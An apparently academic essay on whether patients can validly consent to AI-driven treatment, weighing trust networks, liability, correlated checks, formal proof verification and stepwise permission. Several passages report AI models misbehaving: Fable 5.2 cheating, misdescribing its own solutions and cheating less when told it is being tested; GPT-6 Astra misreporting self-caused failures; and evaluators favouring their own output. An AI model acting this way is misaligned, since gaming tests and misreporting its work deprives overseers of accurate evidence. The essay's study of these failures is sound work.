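The strict version is attractive because each link supplies something that the others can't. A company with an accurate classifier could still sell people's face scans, and its honesty wouldn't make an inaccurate classifier work. Armesto and Kolb defend a similar rule for AI agents, though their conditions differ from the three links. Under their rule, an agent may act without asking only if it has understood the task, used acceptable evidence, followed a permitted method and stayed within its authority. The more serious the action, the more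 confident its operators must be that all four conditions hold. This quickly becomes demanding, because if the conditions are independent, being 99% confident that all four hold requires being about 99.75% confident in each.

Many everyday cases support the compensating version. A parent may sensibly let a learner drive the family to the shops if an instructor sits beside him with a second brake pedal. The learner isn't a trustworthy driver yet, but the instructor makes up for it. If consent required every party to be fully trustworthy, people could hardly consent to anything that involved a trainee.

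Song, Savulescu and Dunn (2026) try to combine the two versions in *Beyond the algorithm*. They count four parts of the network instead of three: the technology, its developers, the professionals who use it, and the social and legal system. In Utah, the professionals would be the reviewing physicians. They then compare two ways of detecting breast cancer. In the first, the software is about 95% accurate across different groups of patients, but its developers are evasive, the doctors lack training and the law on liability is undeveloped. In the second, the software is less than 70% accurate, but its developers are fair and open about its faults and the law protects patients well.

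Comparing the cases by a weighted average of the scores for each part can hide a serious weakness in one part. With equal weights, a network that scored 1 on three parts and 0.2 on the technology would average 0.8, the same as a network that scored 0.8 on everything, but few patients would be indifferent between them. Ranking the parts strictly, with technology first and the others used only to break ties, can give too much weight to a small technical difference. Software that is 96% accurate would rank above software that is 95% accurate, even if nobody at the clinic knew how to use the more accurate software.

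Song and colleagues prefer to set a minimum for each important attribute. A network that falls below any minimum is untrustworthy, however well it scores on the other attributes. If it meets them all, its strengths can make up for its weaknesses, and each attribute's score can be counted differently. For reliability they suggest squaring the score, so that a fall from 0.95 to 0.90 lowers the result by about 0.09 instead of 0.05. Both cancer networks fail, and the one with inaccurate software fails worse because reliability has the highest priority.

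They admit that the minimums are somewhat arbitrary, like conventional cutoffs in statistics, and suggest that experts, developers and regulators could agree on them. Omitting patients from that list is strange if the aim is to support consent, because two patients with the same disease can reasonably want different minimums.

Song and colleagues also concede a point that supports the compensating version. If developers say exactly where the inaccurate software works and where it doesn't, and the law protects patients from foreseeable harm, the software might count as reliable within those limits. The developers' honesty limits what patients are asked to permit to uses the software is good enough for, without improving the software itself.

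Parts of a network may also be worth more together than separately. Song and colleagues discuss a method that could give the technology alone a value of 0.35 and the developers alone 0.20, but the two together 0.75. They don't adopt it because they see no principled way to choose the numbers. Error rates can supply such numbers for the narrower matter of risk, as the calculations below illustrate.

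### Who answers to the patient

Spreading trust over a network could leave a patient with nobody to blame. If the cream scars the patient's face, Nolla can point to the state's permission, the state to the physician's license and the physician to the software. Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, think people trust combinations of institutions and professionals, not an AI system alone. But they warn that moving trust from people to technology can obscure human responsibility. Calling a network trustworthy could obscure it too, since nobody can sue a network or demand an apology from it.

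Song and colleagues propose shared strict liability. AI companies, manufacturers and the professionals who use a system would all owe compensation for harm, and the victim would not have to prove which of them had been careless. They base this on market-share liability, which California's Supreme Court adopted in 1980 in a case about DES, a drug that doctors had given to pregnant women. Some of those women's daughters developed cancer decades later and could not identify the company that had made their mothers' pills. The court allowed them to recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to each one's market share.

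The analogy is imperfect because the DES manufacturers had sold the same drug, so market share was a rough measure of how much harm each had caused. A developer, a clinic and a physician do different things, and there is no similar measure for dividing the blame among them. Splitting the damages can also make each party less careful. A company that could prevent $900,000 of injuries by spending $400,000 has a financial reason to do so if it would otherwise pay for all of them, but not if it would pay only a third. Song and colleagues also don't include regulators among those who would pay.

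A better answer separates the parties that support consent from the party that receives it. The patient's tap releases Nolla, so Nolla should answer to her for the whole service and then recover what it can from its physicians and suppliers. Similarly, a homeowner whose wiring fails complains to the contractor she hired, who can take it up with his electrician. Utah's rule that Nolla may not disclaim liability for harm from the system's outputs fits this answer. The patient's trust can then rest on many parties, while one company owes her an explanation and, if it was at fault, compensation.

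### A chain of vouching

Most patients have no direct evidence about any of these parties except perhaps the regulator. The regulator vouches for the developer, and the developer vouches for the system. Suppose a patient is 90% confident in the regulator's word, and each party's word gives her 90% confidence in the next. If the links fail independently, the probability that the whole chain holds is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. To be 90% confident in the whole chain, she would need about 96.5% confidence in each link.

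People may discount such chains even more heavily than this. Overcoming Bias' *The transitivity of trust* suggests that someone who acts as if a friend had a 1% chance of failing her acts as if a friend's friend had more than a 2% chance, perhaps because she doubts her friend's judgment of other people.

The multiplication also assumes that trust passes along the chain. Computer scientists have often treated trust as transitive, meaning that if A trusts B and B trusts C, then A trusts C. Christianson and Harbison (1997), in *Why isn't trust transitive?*, objected that B could then add to the things A trusts without A's consent, and sometimes without A's knowledge. It would be peculiar for a theory of consent to imply that the Utah patient's tap commits her to trusting Nolla's cloud provider, whoever labeled Nolla's photographs, and anyone those companies trust in turn.

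Christianson (2013), in *Living in an Impossible World*, explains that reliance passes along a chain, even though trust doesn't. If the patient relies on Nolla and Nolla relies on a cloud provider, then she relies on the provider too, even if she has never heard of it. She can therefore face risks from companies she never decided to trust.

In his example, Bob has always had excellent service from a mechanic called Carol, so he recommends her to Alice, who trusts his recommendations. But Carol treated Bob well because she wanted to go out with him, and Alice gets a worse deal, even though Bob was honest and his own trust in Carol was justified. A developer likewise has reasons to treat an inspector better than a customer, so an inspector's good experience may not carry over to customers.

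Another of Christianson's examples, adapted from his earlier paper with Harbison, depends on what words mean to different listeners. Carol stores a spare copy of Bob's secret digital key. Her computer is about to lose power while Bob is offline, so she destroys the copy to keep it from anyone else. She asks Alice to tell Bob that his key is a certain number. Bob knows this message means Carol has destroyed her copy, but Alice takes it literally. Alice reasoned that Bob would believe the message if he heard it, so she could believe it too, wrongly assuming that it meant the same thing to both of them.

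Companies and regulators also use words in ways that outsiders may not recognize. Suppose Nolla reported no serious adverse events to the state, and both understood "serious" to mean an injury needing hospital treatment. The report would be true and would not mislead the state, but a patient who read it on a consent screen might conclude that nobody had developed a painful rash.

Alfano (2015), in *Normative trust as an equivalence relation*, defends the opposite view, that trust is transitive when people trust as they should. If you trust someone with a task and discover that he has given part of it to a person you distrust, you will probably stop trusting him. But this shows only that a bad choice of subcontractor is evidence against the person who made it. You still don't trust the subcontractor. Evidence, rather than trust, passes along the chain, and how much passes depends on whether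 the person vouching is good at judging the thing he vouches for.

### What the missing 0.27 means

The computer scientist Audun Jøsang developed subjective logic, a method that avoids the mistake of reading a result of 0.73 as a 27% chance that the system is unsafe. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) explains that an opinion in this method consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Keeping uncertainty separate matters because having equal evidence on both sides differs from having none, as *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014) points out. A patient who has read fifty good reviews and fifty bad ones knows more than a patient who has read none, though both might call the odds even.

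Jøsang's rule for passing an opinion along a chain is called discounting. Alice multiplies Bob's belief and disbelief by her own belief in Bob, and counts the rest as uncertainty. If each link in the patient's chain has 0.9 belief and 0.1 uncertainty, she has about 0.73 belief in the system's safety, 0.27 uncertainty and no disbelief. The result would be the same if her 0.1 uncertainty about the regulator were distrust instead, because approval from a regulator she distrusts is weak evidence of safety, but not evidence that the software is dangerous.

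*Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment* (2013) criticizes a simpler rule that would turn distrust of a messenger into disbelief of the message, on the grounds that discounting an opinion should generally leave the listener more uncertain.

To turn this uncertainty into a risk, the patient needs a base rate, which is how likely such a system is to be safe before she has any evidence about this one. If 90% of comparable systems are safe, she can assume that hers is 90% likely to be safe even if the chain is broken, which has a 27% chance. The overall chance that her system is safe is then 0.73 + 0.9 × 0.27, or about 97%, which leaves about a 3% chance that it is unsafe. This risk depends heavily on the base rate, and would be nearly 14% if only half of comparable systems were safe.

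### Two checks instead of one

A chain of trust gets weaker with each added link, but a second, separate check can make a patient safer because an unsafe system then has to pass both checks. Subjective logic has different rules for these two cases. *PaTAS* (2025) applies subjective logic to neural networks, and its rule for merging two opinions about the same thing depends on whether their sources are correlated or independent.

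Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI systems are unsafe. A developer's check passes 20% of the unsafe systems and 95% of the safe ones, so 20 unsafe and 855 safe systems pass. A system that passes therefore has a 20 in 875 chance of being unsafe, or about 2.3%. An auditor then applies an equally good check to those 875 systems. How much the auditor's check adds depends on how often it repeats the developer's result.

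| What the system has passed | Unsafe systems remaining | Safe systems remaining | Risk that a passing system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| The developer's check | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| Both, where the auditor's always repeats the developer's | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| Both, where the auditor's repeats it half the time | 12 | 834 | 1.4% |
| Both, where the two are independent | 4 | 812 | 0.5% |

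A user who sees two approvals can't tell which of the last three rows describes her case. If she assumes the checks are independent when one copies the other, she will think the risk is less than a quarter of what it is.

Whether the difference should change her decision depends on what she could gain and lose. Let p be the chance that the system is unsafe. Compared with refusing, she gains a benefit B if the system is safe and suffers a harm H if it isn't. Authorizing it is worthwhile on average if (1 − p) × B is greater than p × H, or equivalently if p is less than B/(B + H). When the harm is 99 times the benefit, p must be below 1%.

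For example, an agent that manages a savings account might earn its owner an extra $100 a year if it is safe and lose her $9,900 if it is not. If only the developer has checked the agent, she can expect to lose about $129 by using it. Adding an auditor's check that repeats the developer's half the time reduces the expected loss to about $42. If the auditor's check is independent, she can expect to gain about $51. She can expect to gain only if the auditor's check repeats the developer's less than about 27% of the time.

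For acne cream, the threshold is probably much looser. If the worst outcome were four times as bad as clear skin is good, the patient could accept a 20% risk, and she wouldn't need any check.

This tests whether authorizing the system is a good bet. It does not fully test consent, because an adult may validly accept a bad bet if she knows what she is doing. But it matters when her consent rests on trust, because she is then relying on the two approvals to have made the risk low enough, not knowingly accepting a 2.3% risk.

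The same arithmetic supports the compensating version. Suppose a more careful developer produced unsafe systems only 2% of the time. One check would then leave a risk of about 0.4%, below the 1% threshold even without an auditor. If risk is the only concern, good engineering can therefore replace a second check, and adding that check can make up for somewhat weaker engineering.

### How checks come to fail together

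Two checks can fail for the same reason even if separate organizations carry them out, and the second then adds less assurance than it seems to. For example, an AI agent that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test could pass both the developer's tests and an honest auditor's. Two auditors who use the same test questions will miss the same faults.

Rules can create the same problem. Bareis (2024), in *The trustification of AI*, notes that where EU law lets companies or third parties assess conformity, users have to trust them. He finds the EU's reasoning slightly circular, since it presents AI as trustworthy because the EU has regulated it. If a mark of conformity rests only on the company's own assessment, the mark and the company's promise give a customer one check, not two.

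Companies can also weaken a genuine check by choosing which results to publish. Suppose a developer privately hires two independent auditors and publishes a report only if it is favorable. An unsafe system's chance of getting at least one pass rises from 20% to 36%. A customer who sees one favorable report then faces a risk of about 3.9% that the system is unsafe, compared with 2.3% if the developer had hired one auditor and published the result either way.

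A layperson can look for dependence without understanding the tests by asking where the auditor got its data, who chose the auditor, and whether the auditor has ever disagreed with the company. Two independent checks as good as those in the table would disagree about nearly 12% of systems, so they would agree on 50 systems in a row only about once in 500 times. Such a run would give her reason to be suspicious, though the suspicion could be wrong, since two excellent checks would also agree nearly always. But a regulator that published its disagreements with companies would give the public some evidence that it wasn't just repeating their conclusions.

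### The Boeing 737 MAX

Airline passengers can't judge flight software either, and they board because the manufacturer and a regulator have both examined the aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. The flight-control software MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically, contributed to both crashes. It was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

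The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA. It attributed the poor oversight to regulatory capture. According to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, the FAA had delegated some of the certification work to Boeing employees and had sometimes overruled its own technical experts.

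The Transportation Department's inspector general examined the same events in a 2021 audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes*. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. An agency can't find the mistakes in an assessment it doesn't understand, so the FAA's approval of MCAS probably added little to Boeing's own. Passengers saw two checks, but their situation was closer to the table's row for two checks that give the same result.

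Perhaps the most worrying finding is that both parties followed the required process. The House committee's staff thought that two crashes of a compliant aircraft in five months were evidence of a flawed regulatory system. Their conclusion resembles Kelp and Simion's point about networks, because checking each party's compliance would have missed the problem. It isn't quite the same, since the investigators also found failings in both parties.

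A second attempt at the check had a similar weakness. The FAA retested the aircraft before letting it fly again, including by simulating how quickly pilots would react if MCAS failed. Senate Commerce Committee staff concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced this testing. The Department of Transportation's inspector general later judged, in *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), that those processes were not effective. That audit covered how Boeing built its aircraft, not how it designed their software, so it is evidence of weak oversight more than of dependence.

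The House report came from Democratic staff, the Senate committee had a Republican chair, and the inspector general belongs to neither party. Their broad agreement that FAA oversight was poor is therefore stronger evidence than any one report, but weaker than three fully independent findings, since the investigators probably used many of the same documents and witnesses.

We can't tell from one disaster how often delegated certification fails. Commercial flying had become much safer over the preceding two decades, and most aircraft that the FAA certified didn't crash. One explanation is that Boeing's engineers were usually good enough that few dangerous designs reached the regulator. If so, their skill had been making up for weak checking by the FAA, and that weakness was hard to see until Boeing made a serious mistake.

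### Minimums for some links and trade-offs above them

The strict view, that all three are always needed, is wrong. Someone who has checked her email assistant's work for two years can have good grounds for trusting it without any regulator, and a patient may not need an audit before she tries a mild cream. Whether overseers are necessary depends on how much is at stake and how good the user's other evidence is. They become hard to replace when the possible harm is large, the user hasn't checked the system's work herself, and nearly everything she knows about it comes from the developer.

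The purely compensating version fails too, because a consenting person cares about more than risk. If a company lies about what it will do with her photographs, she has not agreed to what it actually does, however accurate the system is. An honest company and a diligent regulator also cannot make up for software that cannot do the job, unless they narrow the job to one it can do. The system therefore has to meet a minimum standard of competence at the permitted task. The company that receives her consent has to meet a minimum standard of honesty about what that task is, and must answer to her for the result.

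The surviving view is close to the proposal by Song and colleagues. It differs in that overseers have no fixed minimum of their own, and the acceptable level of risk should depend on the patient's stakes as well as on what experts agree. Above the minimums, strength in one link can make up for weakness in another, but a check should count only to the extent that it could catch what the others miss. If Nolla's software chose chemotherapy instead of acne cream, a patient for whom the harm was 99 times the benefit would have little use for a state approval based on Nolla's own figures. She would need an auditor who had gone to the clinics and read the patients' records.

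## Whether anything backs consent when no person can follow the action

An auditor can review chemotherapy choices because oncologists know roughly what a good choice looks like. But suppose an AI system designs a treatment for one patient's rare cancer, with seven drugs on a schedule that changes hourly, and no oncologist can work out why it should help. Even if her doctor, the developer and the regulator are all honest and diligent, they may have little to tell her about the treatment itself.

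Hardwig defended deferring to experts on the assumption that they have the reasons, even if no single expert has all of them. In the case of the seven drugs, the patient defers to her doctor, the doctor defers to the developer, and the developer's engineers don't know the reasons either. Experts can follow most of what people now let AI do, as a dermatologist can follow an acne prescription, but mathematics has already produced a clear case where they can't.

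### A proof that nobody had understood

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. At five seconds a line, reading it full-time would take almost twelve years. The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, nevertheless certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) pointed out that nobody yet understood the proof.

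This was possible because the proof is formal. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Every step must follow from earlier steps by a fixed rule, so a program that contains only the rules can check the whole proof. In Lean, that program is a small component called the kernel. Checking a proof takes far less ability than finding one, just as a child who can't solve a sudoku can check a completed grid by looking for repeated numbers.

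The child also doesn't need to know whether an honest person filled in the grid. If Anthropic had trained Claude to deceive mathematicians, a false proof would still have had to pass the kernel's check. The acne patient learns about her software's record mainly from Nolla, but a mathematician can ignore everything Anthropic says about Claude. Sutherland (2026) published the raw proof, which unpacks to about 62 gigabytes, with instructions for checking it in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The fastest checker took less than four minutes on a large computer. Dozens of people also compiled Alpöge's code themselves and got the same raw proof.

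### What the checker leaves to trust

Mathematicians must still trust the checkers, which can be wrong. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem in arithmetic. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a checker written by someone else in another programming language. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), the disproof exploited a missing check in the kernel and an unrelated mistake in a week-old version of nanoda.

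Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, concluded that second checkers had not proved worthwhile. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel, and he compared them to a spare car that you tow everywhere and that also fails when you need it. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI specialized in cybersecurity had found further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. He also noted that nanoda's developers had fixed the nanoda bug involved in the Collatz episode a week before anyone reported the kernel bug, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof. Although two checkers can fail together, these mostly failed separately.

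Lean's developers then added checkers that come with proofs of their own soundness. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes one called con-leche. Claude wrote both con-leche and a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem if standard set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked that proof. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program might contain a bug, so the developers also made a version in a second language with a different compiler, which resembles Wheeler's defense against Thompson's trick.

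Claude found the proof and wrote con-leche, one of the programs that checked it, and Sutherland used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to run his checks. An auditor with such ties to a company would inspire little confidence, but this verification holds up because it doesn't depend on them. Lean's official kernel and third-party checkers accepted the same file, and anyone who distrusts Claude can run those without con-leche.

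People must also trust that the formal statement means what they think it means. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who promotes the use of Lean, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). By Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. But a Lean version that covers all natural numbers is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake would be fairly harmless, since nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it.

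For the Riemann hypothesis, this risk was small. The formal statement is two lines long: if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. Human specialists had already added it to Mathlib (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*), so Alpöge could not have adjusted it to suit his proof. Two separate tools confirmed that his theorem was the one in Mathlib.

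Other statements are much harder to read. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them. He also found that for around 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who sees "comes with Lean code" could easily be misled, like the patient who reads "physician-reviewed". With formal checking, people don't have to understand the whole proof, but somebody still has to understand the statement of what it proves.

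### Why most actions have no certificate

The cancer patient would like a certificate that the seven drugs will help her. To state that formally, somebody would have to define "help" and describe her body precisely enough to reason about it. A proof would then show only that the drugs help the body as described. A kernel cannot check whether the description fits her, because that requires blood tests and scans.

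Certificates can partly cover some actions. For instance, the maker of an email assistant could prove that the software around the AI sends messages only to people on a list the user has approved. The user could then rely on that limit without understanding the software or trusting the AI, provided somebody had checked that the formal statement described the limit correctly. The proof wouldn't cover whether the emails were tactful.

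A patient can also recognize many good results without knowing what caused them. If a scan shows that her tumor has shrunk, she can be glad without knowing how the seven drugs shrank it. But while a mathematician can check a proof before relying on it, the scan comes weeks after the patient has agreed to the treatment. Its result can't have been her reason for agreeing, although it may help the next patient decide.

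### AI systems that vouch for other AI systems

When people can't judge an action, another AI system might be able to. It could read all 17 million lines, or compare the seven drugs with every published trial, and report that the plan is sound. But the patient then needs grounds for trusting that second system, and if a third system vouches for the second, she needs grounds for trusting the third.

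Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, argues that adding layers of supervision can make matters worse. An agent that succeeds when its supervisor approves will aim at its own idea of what the supervisor approves of, which only roughly matches doing the task well. A supervisor that is itself a supervised agent does the same. The errors build up unseen because each layer passes on only an approval. If the person at the top can't recover the reasons behind any of these approvals, that person's own approval provides no real check.

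Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI evaluators aren't yet reliable enough to end the regress. The research group Epoch AI gave leading models tasks from its own work, which includes evaluating AI. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra was testing other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, Epoch found that none of six recent models met its standard for employees on any task, and that the models preferred their own output to better human work (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). If a developer used a copy of a model to compare the model's plan with a doctor's, the copy might choose the worse plan without any intent to deceive.

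Researchers had noticed this bias in much older models. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* tested GPT-4 and two weaker models, and found that GPT-4 was considerably better than the other two at recognizing its own writing. This makes it doubtful that evaluators will lose the bias simply by becoming more capable.

Evaluators can also share a blind spot with the system they evaluate. *Alignment and Control* (2026) summarizes an experiment with AI tools that describe another model's internal activity in words, so that an investigator can look for hidden behavior. The researchers built auditing tools from models trained to have a quirk involving Italian food, from models trained to have one involving submarines, and from a control model with neither quirk. In one setting, accuracy at detecting the Italian-food quirk was about 0.65 for the control tool, 0.57 for the submarine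 tool and 0.19 for the Italian-food tool. For the submarine quirk, accuracy was about 0.7 for both the control and Italian-food tools and 0.03 for the submarine tool.

These were small models with artificial quirks, so the numbers may not carry over to large ones, but the pattern held for all seven training methods. A tool that missed a fault it shared with the model it was checking still caught one it didn't share, so no one could have predicted the miss from its good record on other faults. Another Claude is therefore probably not the most useful evaluator for Claude.

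The regress is less serious when an evaluator finds something wrong. Even if the AI that looked for mistakes in Lean's kernel was untrustworthy, Lean's developers could examine and fix the specific lines of code it flagged. Similarly, if an AI reports that drug five is dangerous alongside drug two, an oncologist can look up the interaction. If it reports no problem, she has to rely on the report. AI evaluators can therefore give people good grounds for refusing an action well before they can give good grounds for permitting one.

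To get more out of an approval, Lumbroso proposes that the system state what would have changed each important choice. It might report that it included drug five because the patient's liver results were normal, and would otherwise have left it out. The reason might be invented, but somebody can test it by changing the liver results and running the system again. Lumbroso tried something similar when he had AI systems build a mobile app in a programming language he didn't know. He could test whether the app did what he wanted, and he could read and dispute the reasons for technical choices, but only somebody else could verify them. He offers this as an illustration, not as evidence that the method works. An explanation that passes such tests shows what the system responds to, but not whether the treatment is any good.

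### From cases people can judge to cases they can't

Perhaps the patient's doctors can't follow this plan, but they have checked the same system's plans for 1,000 simpler cancers and found nearly all of them good. People often make such inferences, for example that a pianist who plays Mozart beautifully can probably manage a piece they have never heard.

The inference carries over only if the system does the same kind of thing in both sets of cases. A system that copies standard treatments when it can find them and invents something when it can't could have an excellent record that is no evidence of how good its inventions are. The doctors must also have judged the simpler cases correctly, which is not certain. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming test runs that automatic graders had flagged as cheating by Claude Fable 5.2, and at first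 thinking the graders were faulty. A closer look showed that the graders were right and that peralice had believed the model's inaccurate descriptions of its own solutions.

The same tests bear on a further condition, that the system behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. In one setting that tempted models to take a forbidden shortcut, Fable 5.2 did so in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The previous version, Fable 5.1, went only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. If the pattern is real, somebody who judged Fable 5.2 only in settings labeled as tests would underestimate its cheating by a factor of almost five. When nobody is able to judge an action, a capable system could well conclude that it is not being checked.

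Finally, the error rate must not change too much as cases get harder. Suppose doctors sort cancers into ten levels of difficulty and can judge plans only for the five easiest. They find errors in 0.1% of plans at level one, 0.2% at level two, then 0.4%, 0.8% and 1.6%. If each level has equally many cases, the average is about 0.6%. But the rate doubles with each level, and if that continues, just over half of the plans at level ten will contain an error. The patient can therefore learn more from the trend in the judged cases than from the average, though even the trend might change in the cases nobody can judge.

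Researchers can test part of this inference. They could ask family doctors to judge the easy plans and predict how the system will do on harder ones, then have specialists mark the harder ones. If the predictions are usually right, that is some evidence that similar predictions about plans just too hard for specialists will be right too, although nobody can check those directly. This is the best evidence available for such cases, and it gets weaker the further the plans are beyond what specialists can judge.

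### Permission for one reversible step at a time

A patient who can't find grounds for trusting the whole plan can consent to part of it. She might agree to the first two drugs for a week, with a blood test every morning, provided the doctors stop if her white cell count falls below an agreed level. This agreement can be sensible even if no one understands why the system chose those drugs. The doctors do need to know what the two drugs can do to her in a week and whether they can stop in time, and they may well know both.

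Her trust then rests on the procedure and on the people who carry it out, whom she can assess in the ordinary way. The procedure also changes what she authorizes. She has agreed only to a week of two drugs, not to the full seven-drug schedule that nobody can follow, and the doctors must get her consent for the rest.

Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* that when a developer reads an AI agent's correction to a program before accepting it, the correction's accuracy matters most. If the agent installs the same correction without review, the more important questions are how bad a failure would be, how easily somebody would notice it and how easily the system could recover.

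Reversible steps most often go wrong because no one notices a problem in time to undo it. Suppose an agent may move up to $200 a day out of a woman's savings account, and she can recall any transfer within three days. If she checks every evening, she can recover everything. But if she first checks on the seventh evening, the agent may have moved $1,400, and she can recall only the $600 from the last three days. She has then lost $800, even though each transfer was reversible when it was made. An overseer responsible for thousands of such agents will find it even harder to check in time.

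Some steps can't be undone. Nobody can unread an email, and a company that dismisses its accountants because an agent does their work may be unable to rehire them if the agent fails. Steps that are harmless separately can also add up to something permanent, as with the payments that one person may draft or approve but not both. And if the AI system decides which steps are reversible, the patient is back to trusting the system.

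Going slowly also has risks. A patient with a fast-growing tumor may not have a week to try two drugs first, and the treatment may work only if all seven start together. She would then have to accept or refuse the whole treatment, even though nobody understands it.

### Whether this is a gamble or an authorization

A skeptic would say that the patient can't authorize the AI's action. If consent requires her to understand what sort of thing will happen, and nobody can tell her, then her signature permits nothing in particular. She is accepting a gamble, and on this view the hospital may be right to offer it but shouldn't call her acceptance consent.

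The skeptic is right that she is gambling, but people can authorize gambles. A poker player who loses $50 can't complain that the winner stole it, because he knew what he stood to lose. A dying patient also knows what she stands to lose if her doctors tell her that a treatment might cure her, do nothing or kill her sooner, even though nobody can give her odds. If she lets them try and they are careful and truthful, they don't wrong her even if the treatment fails.

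The skeptic's conclusion holds where nobody can say what is at stake. Suppose the system needs free use of the hospital's network and the internet to manage her treatment, for reasons its engineers can't follow. What she would be agreeing to lose is unclear, and much of the loss might fall on other patients, whose rights she can't waive. Her signature would give the hospital very little justification afterwards.

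A defender of consent can also reply that people have always authorized things that no single person understands. Patients accept general anesthesia, although scientists still disagree about how it works. Voters elect governments that pass thousand-page budgets that probably no minister has read in full.

Somebody understands each part of a budget. The official who wrote the page on fishing subsidies can explain it and can object if another page undermines it. No person can do that for a plan that only an AI system can follow. An election is closer to permission by steps than to a single irrevocable yes, because voters can later remove the government. It is also a poor model for consent, because it binds the people who voted against the winner.

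Anesthesia is a closer comparison, since nobody fully understands how it works. But doctors have given it to many millions of people, and it is usually plain within hours whether a patient has woken up well. The drug also can't behave differently when researchers are watching. An AI system that gave many patients the same unexplained treatment, with results anybody could see, might in time earn this kind of trust. But the patient with the rare cancer is the first person to get her combination of seven drugs. Her doctors can honestly ask her to take a chance on it, as long as they don't claim that somebody knows the plan is sound.

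## Whether consent is valid if the system, developer or regulator had already failed

Doctors treating the woman with the rare cancer can at least tell her truthfully that nobody understands the plan. Other patients consent because they believe somebody has checked, and they may be wrong. When an acne patient taps "agree", the software may already be faulty, the company may be hiding the fault, or the regulator may have approved the software without examining it. Whether her consent is still valid depends partly on who failed, and therefore on who receives the consent.

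### Who receives the consent

Only something that has duties can receive consent. If software owes the patient nothing, her consent releases from a duty only the company that uses the software to treat her, which in the Utah pilot is the developer, Nolla Health. If a future AI system had duties, she might release it too, but the company would still need her consent for its own part in the treatment.

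The developer is often a different company from the clinic that treats the patient. When a clinic runs its app on a model that another firm trained, the clinic asks for the patient's consent and treats her, so the clinic receives the consent and the firm is a third party, like the manufacturer of a surgeon's scalpel. If the firm also keeps her photographs to train its next model, she has to consent to that separately, and the firm receives that consent.

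Regulators and auditors are nearly always third parties, since the patient doesn't permit them to do anything to her. Those who collude with the company are an exception, because Kiener (2022), in *Consenting Under Third-Party Coercion*, counts someone as a third party only if he neither receives the consent nor collaborates with the person who does. An official who helped Nolla conceal a fault would therefore share Nolla's position, but one who was merely lazy would still be a third party.

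### Whether it matters who caused a false belief

Suppose the patient believes that the software works on skin like hers, and it doesn't. Dougherty's *Deception and Consent* sorts theories about such mistakes by where they start. Duty-first theories start with what the receiver of consent owes the person consenting. Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer, for example, treat consent as a transaction that has to be fair, which plausibly requires the receiver to disclose certain facts and avoid certain kinds of deception. On these theories, a receiver who breaches such a duty lacks valid consent. Awareness-first theories start with what the person consenting must know. If she doesn't know it, her consent is invalid, whether the receiver lied to her, a stranger lied to her or she made a mistake.

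Most people think it matters whether Nolla caused the false belief, but an awareness-first theorist can consider this only when judging how badly Nolla behaved. A duty-first theorist has to explain which duties count, since a seller's slight exaggeration does not usually invalidate a sale.

Dougherty defines deception as intentionally causing a false belief, which does not include letting someone keep a false belief she already had. If patients assume that somebody has checked the app, and Nolla says nothing even though it knows nobody has, it would not be deceiving them in this sense, but it might well be breaching a duty to tell them.

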